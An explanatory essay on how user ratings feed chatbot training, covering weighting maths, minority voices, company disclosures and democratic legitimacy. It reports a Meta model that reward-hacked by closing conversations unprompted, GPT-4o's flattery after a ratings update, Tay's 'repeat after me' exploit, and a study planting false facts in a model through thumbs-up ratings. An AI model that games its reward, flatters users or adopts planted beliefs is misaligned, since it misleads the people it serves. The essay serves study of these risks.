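# Whose ratings should shape an AI model? User feedback, manipulation and minority voices

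## How do users' ratings change a chatbot?

Most chatbots show thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beside each answer, and developers can use these ratings, alongside judgments from paid workers, to train later versions of the model. A very large number of people could give such ratings. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's total at 1.2 billion weekly users. Ratings from so many people can show a developer where its model fails, but they can also bring spite, advertising or propaganda into a model that everyone shares. A developer that tries to keep those out has to decide whose ratings count.

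A rater is anyone whose judgment of a model's output is used in training. Some raters are annotators, whom the developer recruits and usually pays. Others are ordinary users of the product, whose signals, such as a thumbs up or down, an emoji reaction or a complaint, are called user feedback.

### From a button to a new model

In pre-training, the developer adjusts a large language model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model predicts well which words follow which in an enormous body of writing. Coyne (2026) points out in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that such a model tends to reproduce the patterns in its training data, including harmful and biased speech. Developers therefore add preference tuning, which makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers that raters favoured. The best-known version is reinforcement learning from human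 feedback (RLHF).

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to move her father into a care home, and she presses thumbs-up on an answer advising her to give real weight to her own health and career. If she is using ChatGPT, OpenAI may then train on the entire conversation, not only the answer she liked, according to its page *How your data is used to improve model performance*. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) represents feedback used in training as a triple $(x, y, f)$, which contains the prompt $x$, the model's answer $y$ and the rating $f$, but not the user's reasons for the rating. The value of $f$ is $+1$ for a thumbs-up and $-1$ for a thumbs-down.

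A developer can use these triples to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how highly an answer would be rated. The developer then has the chatbot write new answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Because the reward model can score answers that no person has seen, a few ratings can influence many training steps.

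The alternative is to skip the reward model and tune the chatbot on the triples directly. Hilel and colleagues do this with a published method called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which assigns each rating a loss, a number that training tries to make small:

$$\ell(\theta; x,y,f) = 1-\sigma\big(\beta f\,(r-z_0)\big), \qquad r=\log q_{\text{new}}-\log q_{\text{old}}$$

Here $q_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training, with parameters $\theta$, gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $q_{\text{old}}$ is the same probability for a copy frozen before the update. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The term $z_0$ measures how far the model has drifted overall from the frozen copy on that prompt, and $\beta$ sets the trade-off between fitting the feedback and staying close to the copy. At the start the two models are identical, so $r$ and $z_0$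 are both zero and the loss is one half. If training doubles the probability of the care-home answer, then with $\beta = 1$ and $z_0$ still near zero, the loss on the woman's thumbs-up falls to one third. If she had pressed thumbs-down, the same doubling would have raised the loss to two thirds, so training would have made the answer less likely instead.

Whichever method the developer uses, all users share one set of parameters, so an adjustment that makes one answer more likely also changes the answers to similar questions from people who have never rated anything. Developers release these changes in batches. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI counts five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year. It rolled out the last of them over two days in April 2025, then withdrew it because the model had begun to flatter users.

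Ratings from users are only one ingredient in such an update. OpenAI describes training on several reward signals at once, covering among other things whether answers are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them, and it notes that the relative weighting of these signals shapes the resulting behaviour. If $R_k$ is the score from signal $k$, the simplest combination is

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k \lambda_k R_k(x,y),$$

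and the $\lambda$ attached to user feedback limits what all users together can achieve, however the developer counts them among themselves.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can also affect a chatbot without entering its training data. Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, their choices between side-by-side answers and their usage patterns. OpenAI uses this feedback to help decide which model everyone receives, and cleaning the training data does not affect it.

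### A weight for every rater

The question of whose ratings count has a compact mathematical form. Let there be $m$ raters, and let rater $i$ supply $n_i$ ratings. The developer chooses parameters that minimise

$$L(\theta)=\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i \sum_{j=1}^{n_i} \ell(\theta; x_{ij}, y_{ij}, f_{ij}),$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on a single rating and $w_i$ is the weight of rater $i$. The same expression serves for training a reward model or for tuning the chatbot directly; only $\ell$ changes. Equal counting sets every $w_i$ to 1. Filtering, the removal of a rater's contributions before training, sets that rater's $w_i$ to 0. Trust-weighting lets $w_i$ vary with an estimate of how reliable the rater is. A developer that feeds in the raw data has also picked a set of weights, whether or not anyone at the company thought of it as a choice.

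Some arithmetic shows what the weights do. Take a reward model that estimates the probability $p$ of a thumbs-up, with the usual loss of $-\log p$ for each thumbs-up and $-\log(1-p)$ for each thumbs-down. If the raters who press thumbs-up have total weight $U$ and those who press thumbs-down have total weight $D$, the loss is smallest at

$$p=\frac{U}{U+D}.$$

So the reward model works as a weighted vote. If 100 people each rate the care-home answer once, 80 up and 20 down, equal weighting gives $p = 0.80$. If the developer halves the weight of the 20 objectors, $p$ rises to 0.89. Filtering them out raises $p$ to 1 and leaves no trace of their objections in the reward model. Doubling their weight, as a developer might for a group it thinks is underrepresented in its data, lowers $p$ to 0.67.

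The weighted sum is one family of aggregation rules, the procedures that turn many raters' judgments into a single training target. Coyne notes that developers also choose whether to pass on the share of raters who approved or only the majority's verdict. In the example, the majority's verdict is yes, so taking a majority vote on this answer has exactly the same effect as deleting the 20 objectors, though no one has judged any of them unreliable.

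Equal weighting can mean equal weight per rating or per person. If every $w_i$ is 1, a person who rates 500 answers has 500 times the influence of a person who rates one. Setting $w_i = 1/n_i$, where $n_i$ is the number of answers person $i$ has rated, gives each rater the same total influence, although a person could still gain more by opening extra accounts. No choice of weights helps people who never rate anything, because they have no ratings to weight.

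### People the developer chose, and people who turned up

According to Coyne, developers selecting annotators decide how many to hire, what qualifications to ask for, whether to draw them at random or make them representative of the population, and whether to drop anyone who gives too many unexpected responses. Annotators then follow instructions. Anthropic, for instance, has human reviewers evaluate several responses to the same prompt for quality, helpfulness, safety and accuracy. Developers can check the work by slipping in questions whose answers are fixed in advance, called gold labels, or by measuring how often annotators agree.

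Almost none of this applies to users. Nobody tells them what a thumbs-up should mean, so one person may be rewarding accuracy and another a pleasant tone. They rate their own conversations, which nobody else has seen, so there is usually no second rating of the same answer to compare. Rating is also optional, and most answers receive none. If one in a thousand of OpenAI's weekly users rated a single answer each week, the company would collect 1.2 million ratings a week, but it would have none from the other 999 in every thousand, who might differ from the users who gave ratings.

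Collecting more ratings does not fix this, because more ratings from the same sort of person only make the estimate of that sort of person's taste more precise. Users do have an advantage over annotators, because they asked the question for a reason and often know how things turned out. This is why OpenAI calls their ratings often useful and takes a thumbs-down to mean that something usually did go wrong.

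### Four kinds of unwelcome rating

Return to the care-home answer, and suppose that four other people receive much the same advice and press thumbs-down.

- One meant to press the copy button, or was annoyed that the app was slow. This rating is careless.
- One believes that Medicare, the American public health insurance for older people, pays for long-term residential care, and marks the answer down for saying that it generally does not. This rating is mistaken.
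- One understood the answer perfectly well and rejects it, holding that children owe their parents care at home whatever it costs them. This rating is dissenting.
- One works for a home-care agency and wants the chatbot to steer families away from its competitors. This rating is hostile.

All four can look the same in the dataset, with similar prompts, similar answers and $f=-1$, but a developer has reason to treat them very differently. Careless ratings do the least harm. If they are random, they pull every estimate towards one half without changing which answer scores higher. For example, if a tenth of raters chose at random, an answer that 80 per cent of people like would score 77 per cent. Mistaken ratings are worse because people share misconceptions, and collecting more ratings does not reduce an error that many raters share.

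Dissenting ratings also cluster, because people who share a religion, a region or an illness may judge a whole class of answers differently from everyone else. Honest raters whose judgments differ in this systematic way are called minority raters. Hostile ratings cluster by design, especially in brigading, where a group acts together to swing the result. Those meant to make the trained model behave as their supplier wants are called poisoning. A statistical test for clusters will therefore pick up misinformed raters, minority raters and brigades without distinguishing them. Separating them takes evidence from outside the triple, such as the text of the conversation, the history of the account or the timing of the ratings.

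Even with that evidence, whether a rater is mistaken or dissenting depends on which of three roles, distinguished by Coyne, the developer wants raters to fill. Raters may apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to examine. Any departure from what the designers would have said is then an error, which they may overrule freely. Raters may instead supply evidence. If the evidence concerns a fact, such as what Medicare covers, disagreement suggests that somebody is wrong, and expertise is a fair reason to give one rater more weight than another. If it concerns what a community thinks, the disagreement is part of the finding, and averaging it away falsifies the result. Or raters may hold a degree of authority, so that their judgment binds the developer because of whom they represent, not because they are likely to be correct.

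The care-home dissenter's rating is noise in the first role, a data point in a survey of community opinion in the second, and something like a vote in the third. But ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't work well as votes. Coyne argues that raters gain authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to be bound by them. Users who choose to rate fail the first condition. This weakens any claim that a raw count of ratings is democratic, but it doesn't give the developer grounds to treat the dissenter as mistaken.

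### What the companies disclose

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each state that rating an answer lets the company use the conversation in ways the user may otherwise have refused. OpenAI can train on a whole conversation if the user rates an answer in it, even if that user has opted out of training. According to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, the company stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and may use it to train its models, among other purposes. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), a user who has switched off the setting that saves activity and then sends feedback also sends Google the last 24 hours of chats. Specially trained teams review feedback, and Google uses it to develop "machine-learning technologies". For its research tool Gemini Notebook, Google promises in *What happens when you send feedback* not to use notebook content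 to train its foundational models directly unless the user chooses to provide feedback.

Meta is vaguer. It lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data and mentions "human ratings" as one kind of label the data may have, but doesn't say whose ratings they are. It also reserves the right to use feedback in chats between customers and businesses to improve its AI. Meta researchers have also trained a model on the "Love" reactions that users leave on chatbot messages.

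The people whose ratings can influence a model are mainly consumers. OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default, and Google excludes Workspace and education accounts in Gemini Notebook from training, even when those users rate a response thumbs up or down.

None of the four companies publishes how many ratings it receives, what share of users send them, or what fraction is used in training. OpenAI has confirmed that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings served as a reward signal in the April 2025 update, but it gave no figure for their weight. Laws that require companies to describe their training data have not produced these figures. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under the EU's AI Act, confirms that interactions with ChatGPT and Codex may be used to train the model but does not mention ratings. The trade publication PYMNTS found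 that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic filed under a California law in January 2026 were similarly general and named no specific datasets.

The companies also do not disclose how they screen the users who rate, or whether they give some users' ratings more weight than others. Their privacy measures make this harder to determine from outside. Anthropic removes the user ID from feedback before using it and does not combine the feedback with the person's other conversations. Google disconnects feedback from the account before reviewers see it. To weight ratings by user, a developer must know which ones came from the same person. It could calculate the weights before removing the user's identity, or link each person's ratings with a pseudonym, but neither company discloses whether it does either.

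## Why should ordinary users' ratings count?

Researchers who train language models on human judgments have mostly gotten them from paid workers. *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning* (Kirk, Bean and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 95 papers and found that nearly all the work on large language models relied on crowdworkers, who do small tasks for pay on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In at least 13 papers, the researchers did part of the work themselves, such as writing ethical scenarios or evaluating answers.

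People who want ordinary users to have more influence often call it "democratic", a word that covers three separate arguments:

- **Evidence.** Users know things that developers and their annotators do not, so their ratings can make the model better.
- **Legitimacy.** People whose lives a chatbot affects deserve a say in how it behaves, whether or not their say improves it.
- **Accountability.** An open channel exposes failures that the developer did not think to look for, or would prefer to ignore.

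The arguments lead to different policies. A developer that treats ratings as evidence may discount the ones that prove unreliable. If people are owed a say, they keep it even when they are wrong. Accountability requires only that a complaint reach someone who has to act on it, so it doesn't have to enter the training data.

### What users know

The woman who asked about a care home knows her father's temperament, the family's finances and what her siblings will put up with, while an annotator reading the same answer knows none of this. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt (2024) argue more generally in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that knowledge is spread across a society. They compare a developer to an organisation assessing its strengths and weaknesses, which gets a richer picture by asking staff at every level than by asking only the top managers.

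The evidence is mixed on whether models learn this knowledge from users' feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied implicit feedback, the corrections and complaints that people type during a conversation, such as asking for a label on the y-axis of a plot. They labelled 109 conversations from two public collections. In the later turns, more than half of the users' messages contained feedback, and little of it was praise.

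Liu and colleagues then had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, rewrite answers that users had complained about, once with the complaint in view and once from the original question alone. They trained small models on 20,000 rewrites of each kind and compared them on two benchmarks. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, one of these models, Vicuna-7B, rose from 6.09 before training to 6.86 with the complaints and 6.38 without them. On WildBench, whose questions are longer and harder, it fell from 26.0 to 23.4 with the complaints but rose to 28.0 without them. One explanation they offer is that WildBench requests are already precise, and a model trained to guess at unspoken wishes may follow precise instructions less closely.

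They also tried KTO, which trains directly on approval and disapproval. With feedback from one of the two collections, Vicuna's MT-Bench score stayed the same and its WildBench score fell to 21.3, although a second model improved somewhat.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, replied that the feedback had looked worse than it was because other models had done the grading. So that they would know the right answers, they had a model plant errors in good answers to 500 hard questions. One error removed a condition from a database command, so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to repair each answer, with and without a simulated user's comment. The larger model fixed 86 per cent of the errors without the comment and 96 per cent with it. The smaller model's rate rose from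 43 per cent to 78 per cent with the comment.

These comments explained how to fix the error, which a thumbs-down cannot do. On part of the data, Don-Yehiya and colleagues replaced the explanation with a bare statement that the answer was wrong. The smaller model's success rate rose from 49 to 60 per cent with the bare statement and to 81 per cent with the full explanation. For both models, the bare statement gave about a third of the benefit, so most of what users know is lost if they can only press a button.

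Don-Yehiya and colleagues found gains with complaints from real conversations too, but this evidence is weaker. They could check only whether the new answer did what the user had asked, which favours a model that has seen the request, and human annotators agreed with the automatic check only slightly more often than chance. They trained no models, so their results don't overturn the fall in WildBench scores, although a model graded that benchmark too.

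One study also had a model judge which real complaints should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and it picked 48 per cent. The rest were personal, like the complaint of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and then said it should be vegan. Training a shared model on that complaint would serve the person who made it but might annoy the next person who asks for a pasta recipe.

### Meta's test with Love reactions

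Meta has tried learning from ordinary users of its live Meta AI chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction, which users can add by pressing and holding a reply. They chose it over the thumbs-up because it was more strongly associated with new users still being active in the second week. This held after they controlled for first-day use. The finding is still only a correlation, since people who tend to give Love reactions may also be more likely to keep using the chatbot.

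Only about one reply in a thousand received a heart. Han and colleagues assembled a million examples, raised the share with hearts to 10 per cent, and trained a reward model to estimate

$$P[\text{Love}]=\Pr(\text{Love reaction}\mid \text{conversation, reply}).$$

Every reply without a heart counted as a zero, so a useful answer that got no heart had the same label as one the user hated. Even so, the reward model predicted hearts well. Given one reply with a heart and one without, it scored the first higher 85 per cent of the time. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions Meta had seen among live users.

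Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a chatbot. All three had a weight of 0.7 on a helpfulness reward and 0.3 on a safety reward, both based on annotators' judgments. The weight on Love was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. These weights correspond to $\lambda$ in the earlier formula, except that Meta applied each reward to its own set of prompts. Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, and each version received at least a million prompts.

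| | Love weight 0 | Love weight 0.1 | Love weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love reactions per 100,000 replies | 100 | 110 | 128 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe replies in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.7% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 per cent gain at the highest weight is well beyond chance, though it amounts to 28 extra hearts in 100,000 replies. The 9.7 per cent gain at the middle weight is less certain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 1 to about 19 per cent. That interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt as independent when one person can send many.

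The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. But people often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to receive one. The version that gave hearts the most weight began to end conversations that the user had not finished. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye, and it did so again at every later turn. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a measure while defeating its purpose.

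The reward model was also poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and it gave justified refusals low scores because people rarely like being refused. Han and colleagues tried filtering the problematic examples out of the data, saw little improvement, and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem in public conversations, where prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When they read these prompts, they found users praising a chatbot for complying with requests it should have refused.

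The helpfulness score comes from annotators, who may be wrong when they disagree with users. That could explain some of the 16 per cent fall in helpfulness at the highest weight, but not the endless goodbyes, which serve no one. Meta's test shows that a developer can learn what makes people press a heart, but it is much weaker evidence that people were better off. Meta's researchers, not its users, judged 0.1 a healthier weight than 0.3.

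### How far raters disagree

The case for hearing from more people depends largely on people wanting different things, and the PRISM dataset suggests that they do. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, paid 1,500 English speakers from 75 countries to hold about 8,000 conversations with 21 language models. Each opening message drew replies from up to four models, and participants rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers deliberately sought disagreement by asking for some conversations about participants' values and some about controversial subjects.

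Participants agreed that models should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of these qualities between 86 and 89 out of 100 on average. They were split on whether a model's values should match their own, with an average of 54 and a wide spread. Their favourite models also differed. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among participants in the United States than it did overall, while a small model from the French company Mistral ranked seven places higher among those in Africa. Some of these shifts may be due to chance, since rankings from random groups of 100 people also varied a good deal. But Kirk and colleagues found that personal differences in ratings persisted even when people asked the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked, in effect, whether God exists.

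They also simulated what happens when a small group picks one model for everybody. When the group was 100 white Americans, the American sample as a whole was, if anything, slightly more satisfied than when it was 100 representative Americans, but non-white participants were less satisfied. An average over all users would have hidden that loss. No choice could have pleased everyone, since even the most popular model in the American sample was people's first choice only 45 per cent of the time, with just three others to compete against.

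This is good evidence that it matters who does the rating, but weaker evidence for collecting ratings through a button that anyone can press. Kirk and colleagues recruited their participants and matched two of their samples to the British and American censuses, yet the group was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. A developer that waits for people to click does none of this balancing.

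### Who clicks, and what a click means

A little algebra shows how far the clicks can be from the opinions of users. Suppose a share $s$ of users like an answer. Let $a$ be the probability that a user who likes it presses thumbs-up, and $b$ the probability that a user who dislikes it presses thumbs-down. The share of ratings that are positive is

$$\frac{sa}{sa+(1-s)b}.$$

If 80 per cent of users like an answer, and happy and unhappy users are equally likely to rate it, 80 per cent of the ratings are positive. If unhappy users are twice as likely to rate it, the figure falls to 67 per cent. If they are five times as likely, it falls to 44 per cent, so most ratings are negative even though four in five users like the answer. The developer sees only the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down, but there are three unknowns: the share of users who like the answer, $s$, and the rate at which each group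 clicks. The developer cannot work out $s$ without finding out what the users who left no rating thought.

How often users give feedback also depends on what they are doing. At Meta, hearts were concentrated in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing. Someone who uses the same chatbot to check a tax form probably sends few hearts, and so has little influence on a model trained to get more of them.

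When people do click, they may not be giving a considered view. Some of the hearts Meta collected were a way of saying goodbye. In PRISM, participants first said in a survey which qualities mattered to them, and later said which qualities had made them choose a particular reply. The two sets of answers were only weakly correlated. Kirk and colleagues think the design of the task may be partly responsible, but a developer still has to decide whether to follow what people say they want or what they reward in the moment. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people can prefer things that are bad for them, as when users want chatbots to seem human despite evidence of harm.

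The people most affected by a chatbot's answer sometimes can't rate it because they aren't in the conversation. Examples are the father in the care-home case and an employee whose manager asks a chatbot to help write a dismissal letter. Political philosophers call the difficulty of deciding who belongs in a collective decision the boundary problem. If everyone affected by a chatbot used across the world had to take part, that would include nearly everybody, which is impossible in practice. But counting only those who click a rating button leaves out people with a great deal at stake.

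Skewed participation is a more serious problem for the legitimacy argument than for the evidence argument. A developer using ratings as evidence can sometimes measure the skew and correct for it, but the legitimacy argument depends on the right people having had their say.

### Are people owed a say?

*Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) carefully examines the legitimacy argument. It starts from the fact that reasonable people disagree about what is right and no one can prove that their own answer is correct. A developer therefore cannot justify building its values into a model simply by saying that they are true. If the people affected chose the values, their participation might provide a political justification in place of the missing proof.

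Steingrüber and Baum warn that RLHF, a technique for putting values into a model, works equally well whether experts or the public supply those values. Collecting thumbs-up ratings therefore does not make a company democratic if the company still decides what the ratings are for.

One way to defend a public say is by its results, since large groups can be wiser than their members. The usual support for this is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each of $m$ voters, with $m$ odd, independently has a probability $p$ of being right, the majority is right with probability

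$$P_m=\sum_{k=(m+1)/2}^{m}\binom{m}{k}p^k(1-p)^{m-k}.$$

If each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 101 voters is right about 84 per cent of the time, and a majority of 1,001 is right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But if each voter's chance is only 45 per cent, as it might be on a commonly misunderstood point such as what Medicare covers, the larger group is almost certain to be wrong. Real voters also influence one another, so their judgments are not independent, though Steingrüber and Baum note that weaker versions of Condorcet's jury theorem can allow for some of this. They add that a panel of experts could use the same theorem to defend its own majority decisions, and that the theorem assumes there is a correct answer. That assumption is awkward for people who argue for democracy because they doubt that a correct answer exists.

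The other defence is that imposing values on people is wrong in itself, however good the results. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an assistant that refuses to buy meat because of the values its developer gave it. They think the most promising objection is that the developer is coercing the user. They say anyone who makes this objection has to show that restricting people through an AI system can amount to coercion, that the coercion is unjustified, that a democratic procedure could justify it, and that rule by experts could not prevent it.

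Each step of this argument can be challenged. If the user can easily switch to another assistant, or go to the shop, the refusal is no more coercive than a supermarket that sells only vegan food. Experts might also be able to justify their choices by giving each moral theory $i$ a probability $p_i$, working out how choiceworthy that theory makes an action $a$, written $C_i(a)$, and choosing the action with the highest $\sum_i p_i C_i(a)$. Democratic procedures rest on values such as equality that some participants may reject, and whatever everyone can agree on may be too limited to guide a model. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that neither experts nor the public may be enough alone. They favour combining the two, at least in some settings, with safeguards against monopoly and against AI systems that all have the same values.

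Their point about switching is a good one for users. A person who dislikes one chatbot's values has less to complain about if other chatbots have different values. But the point does not apply to the father in the care-home case, who did not choose the chatbot his daughter consulted and cannot switch to another.

Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes broader and deeper public participation in the governance of AI. He argues that such participation answers no real demand for legitimacy, overlaps with existing governance structures, and uses so many resources that it leads to injustices. He also thinks it is morally short-sighted, which creates new oversights, and is the wrong kind of response to the injustices that motivate it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of collective decision-making more democratic.

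Some of these objections are weaker against ratings than against public meetings. Rating a response takes a second, and existing institutions rarely settle how a chatbot should weigh a daughter's career against her father's wishes. The charge of short-sightedness is stronger, because a system that counts clicks will overlook whatever people don't click on.

In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) identify eight common arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions, though they accept that it may have real drawbacks. In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) argue that being heard matters even if it changes nothing. They draw on research showing that people are more satisfied with a decision, even one that goes against them, if they think the process was fair. In one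 experiment, groups could discuss and alter how an algorithm had divided some goods. Four-fifths of the groups changed nothing, yet having this control made people see the process as fairer.

Wielinga and Buijsman concede that the participants may simply have discovered that the division was already a good one. People can also feel fairly treated when they are not. Even if we accept the argument in full, it requires decision-makers to be willing to consider what people need and to make that willingness clear, which takes more than a feedback button. A user who presses thumbs-down and never hears what came of it gets very little of that consideration or assurance. Public panels, in which selected people deliberate together, come closer to providing both.

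### What an open channel can expose

Developers test for the failures they can imagine. González Barman and colleagues argue that people in different social positions notice different things, citing primate research as an example. Researchers had long explained primate hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males, and this bias became apparent only when more women entered the field and paid attention to females' behaviour. Those women were trained scientists, so the case is only an analogy for chatbot users.

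The planted errors provide more direct evidence. Developers increasingly use one model to grade another, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that the grader tends to miss the same errors as the model it grades. They took errors that the larger model had fixed only with the help of a user's comment, and had a stronger model compare the corrected and uncorrected answers. It chose the corrected answer just 55 per cent of the time. In another test, a model acting as judge recognised 88 per cent of good repairs when it could have fixed the error by itself, but 72 per cent when it would have needed the comment. Automatic checks are therefore less reliable on errors that models can't fix without a user's comment, which are the ones developers most need people to report.

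Of the arguments for counting ordinary users' ratings, accountability is the least weakened when those ratings are unrepresentative. One accurate report that a command from a chatbot deletes every account is enough to reveal the fault, whoever sends it and however few others complain. But the report has to describe what went wrong, someone has to read it, and outsiders have to be able to see whether the company responded. Thumbs-down ratings go privately to the developer, so users can tell a company about a fault through them but cannot hold it accountable for leaving the fault unfixed.

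## What went wrong when systems learned from anyone?

Microsoft launched the chatbot Tay on 23 March 2016 and shut it down within a day, after it had tweeted praise of Hitler. People often cite Tay when they warn against letting the public shape a chatbot, but the attack on it did not involve ratings. Better evidence about ratings comes from experiments in which researchers planted false facts using only thumbs-up and thumbs-down, and from a 2025 ChatGPT update that went wrong without any attacker.

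### What happened to Tay

Microsoft built Tay to chat in the style of a 19-year-old American girl and let anyone talk to it on Twitter and two messaging apps. In 16 hours it sent more than 96,000 tweets, according to New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm*. Some were violent abuse of feminists and Jews.

Microsoft's official account, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), opens with an apology. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack", CNNMoney reported, and admitted to "a critical oversight for this specific attack", although it had prepared for many other kinds of abuse. It promised to keep Tay offline until its engineers could better anticipate malicious intent.

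If a user told the chatbot Tay to "repeat after me", it repeated whatever came next. Exploring Possibility Space (2016), a blog by someone with experience in software development, traced the attack through posts on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The first thread about Tay began at 11:00. For almost six hours people baited it more or less at random, which amused them but did no great damage. At about 16:50 somebody stumbled on the command, and five minutes later another user posted instructions for others.

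An organised attack used this command, and Microsoft took Tay offline within a day. It is much less certain that Tay learned its racism from users, as many people remember. Despite its title, The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) reports that many of the nastiest tweets copied what users had typed, though it gives no count. Tay generated other tweets itself. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". Tay may have learned this from trolls, but it may equally have been a weak language system joining words that often occur together. Tay also called feminism a cancer and declared its love for feminism within the same 15 hours, which suggests that trolls had not taught it a consistent doctrine.

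Writers on security still disagree about whether the text that users made Tay repeat changed its later behaviour. According to PromptRiskDB, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, users skewed the data from which Tay learned, partly through the repeat command. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* argues that they exploited a built-in function and taught Tay nothing. Exploring Possibility Space first took the former view, but retracted it the same day because its author could find no case in which Tay reused the planted text later. The author had no access to Tay's code and admitted that the analysis might be wrong. Microsoft's first statement, which The Verge reproduced, linked the inappropriate replies to Tay's learning but did not explain what Tay had learned or how.

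Even if Tay did learn some of its abuse, the case is weak evidence about rating buttons. The trolls supplied the words, and the results were public within seconds. A rater can only approve or disapprove of what a model has already written, and the developer has time to inspect the ratings before training on them. The trolls' behavior is still relevant, though. Strangers with nothing to gain but amusement spent hours looking for a weakness and shared it as soon as they found one. There is no reason to think such people would leave a rating button alone, and Meta later found trolls in the feedback on its BlenderBot 3 chatbot.

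Exploring Possibility Space also quotes a developer whose hobby chatbot learned from its users. It started making racist remarks a day or two after it went live, and the logs showed that one hostile person was responsible. The developer left it running, and after some months of talking to other people it made such remarks much less often. This is only an anecdote from an internet forum, but it is a clearer case of a chatbot picking up abuse from a user than most of what happened to Tay.

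### XiaoIce and the missing trolls

Microsoft had already released a similar chatbot, XiaoIce, in China in 2014. CNNMoney reported that 40 million people were using it "without issue". Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* notes that some of the press called it the "nicer" or "kinder" of the two. The comparison suggests that the technology was sound and the American public had spoiled it.

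That doesn't follow, because the two chatbots differed in more than their users. XiaoIce had been running for two years, and people often turned to it when they had lost a job or had a broken heart. Tay was new, and it posted on a public site where trolls could pass screenshots around. XiaoIce also refused to discuss some subjects. *Microsoft Confirms Its Chinese-Language Chatbot Filters Certain Topics* (Lui, 2016) reported that Microsoft confirmed the filtering in November 2016 without clarifying whether it covered politically sensitive conversations. Tay had some protection of this sort too, including prepared replies about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after a police officer put him in a chokehold. The comparison therefore can't isolate the effect of either the users or the filtering.

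XiaoIce ran into trouble later, though not with trolls. *Chinese chatbots apparently re-educated after political faux pas* (Li and Jourdan, 2017) reported that it was one of two chatbots to disappear in August 2017 from QQ, the Chinese company Tencent's messaging service. XiaoIce had told users that its "China Dream", a phrase President Xi Jinping uses for national renewal, was to move to the United States. Many users might have given that answer a thumbs-up, but the objection that mattered didn't come from users.

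### Planting a fact with a thumbs-up

Learning from ratings looks safer than learning from users' messages, as Tay did, because people assume that one person's ratings will be lost among everyone else's, that preference tuning changes a model's tone and manners but not its stock of facts, and that raters cannot write the answers. Hilel and colleagues tested all three assumptions by simulating an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can only type prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The attacker prompts the model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, and gives it a thumbs-up when it does.

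The researchers used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and invented an animal called a wag. The training set had 2,000 ratings, of which 200 were hostile and 1,800 came from a public dataset that stood in for honest users. To measure the effect, they showed the model pairs of statements, one planted and one of the kind it would have given before the attack, and recorded which it gave the higher probability. The model favoured the planted statement 5 per cent of the time before training. After training, it did so 51 per cent of the time with the simpler version of the attack, and 65 per cent with a version that also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. When the attacker could write the answers as well as rate them, the figure was 97 per cent. Scores on a general knowledge test stayed at around 60 per cent, so a developer who checked only the model's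 overall ability would not have noticed the attack.

A model choosing at random between two options would score 50 per cent, so the simpler attack removed the model's preference for the harmless answer without giving it much preference for the false one. The stronger attack did produce a preference for the false answer, but a model that prefers one of two sentences may not write it when it isn't given the options. Hilel and colleagues tested this in a later version of the work, presented as a workshop poster at ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference. When they asked the model an open question about the invented animal, it gave the planted answer only 11 per cent of the time, even with a large volume of training data. For false news, the figure was 8 per cent.

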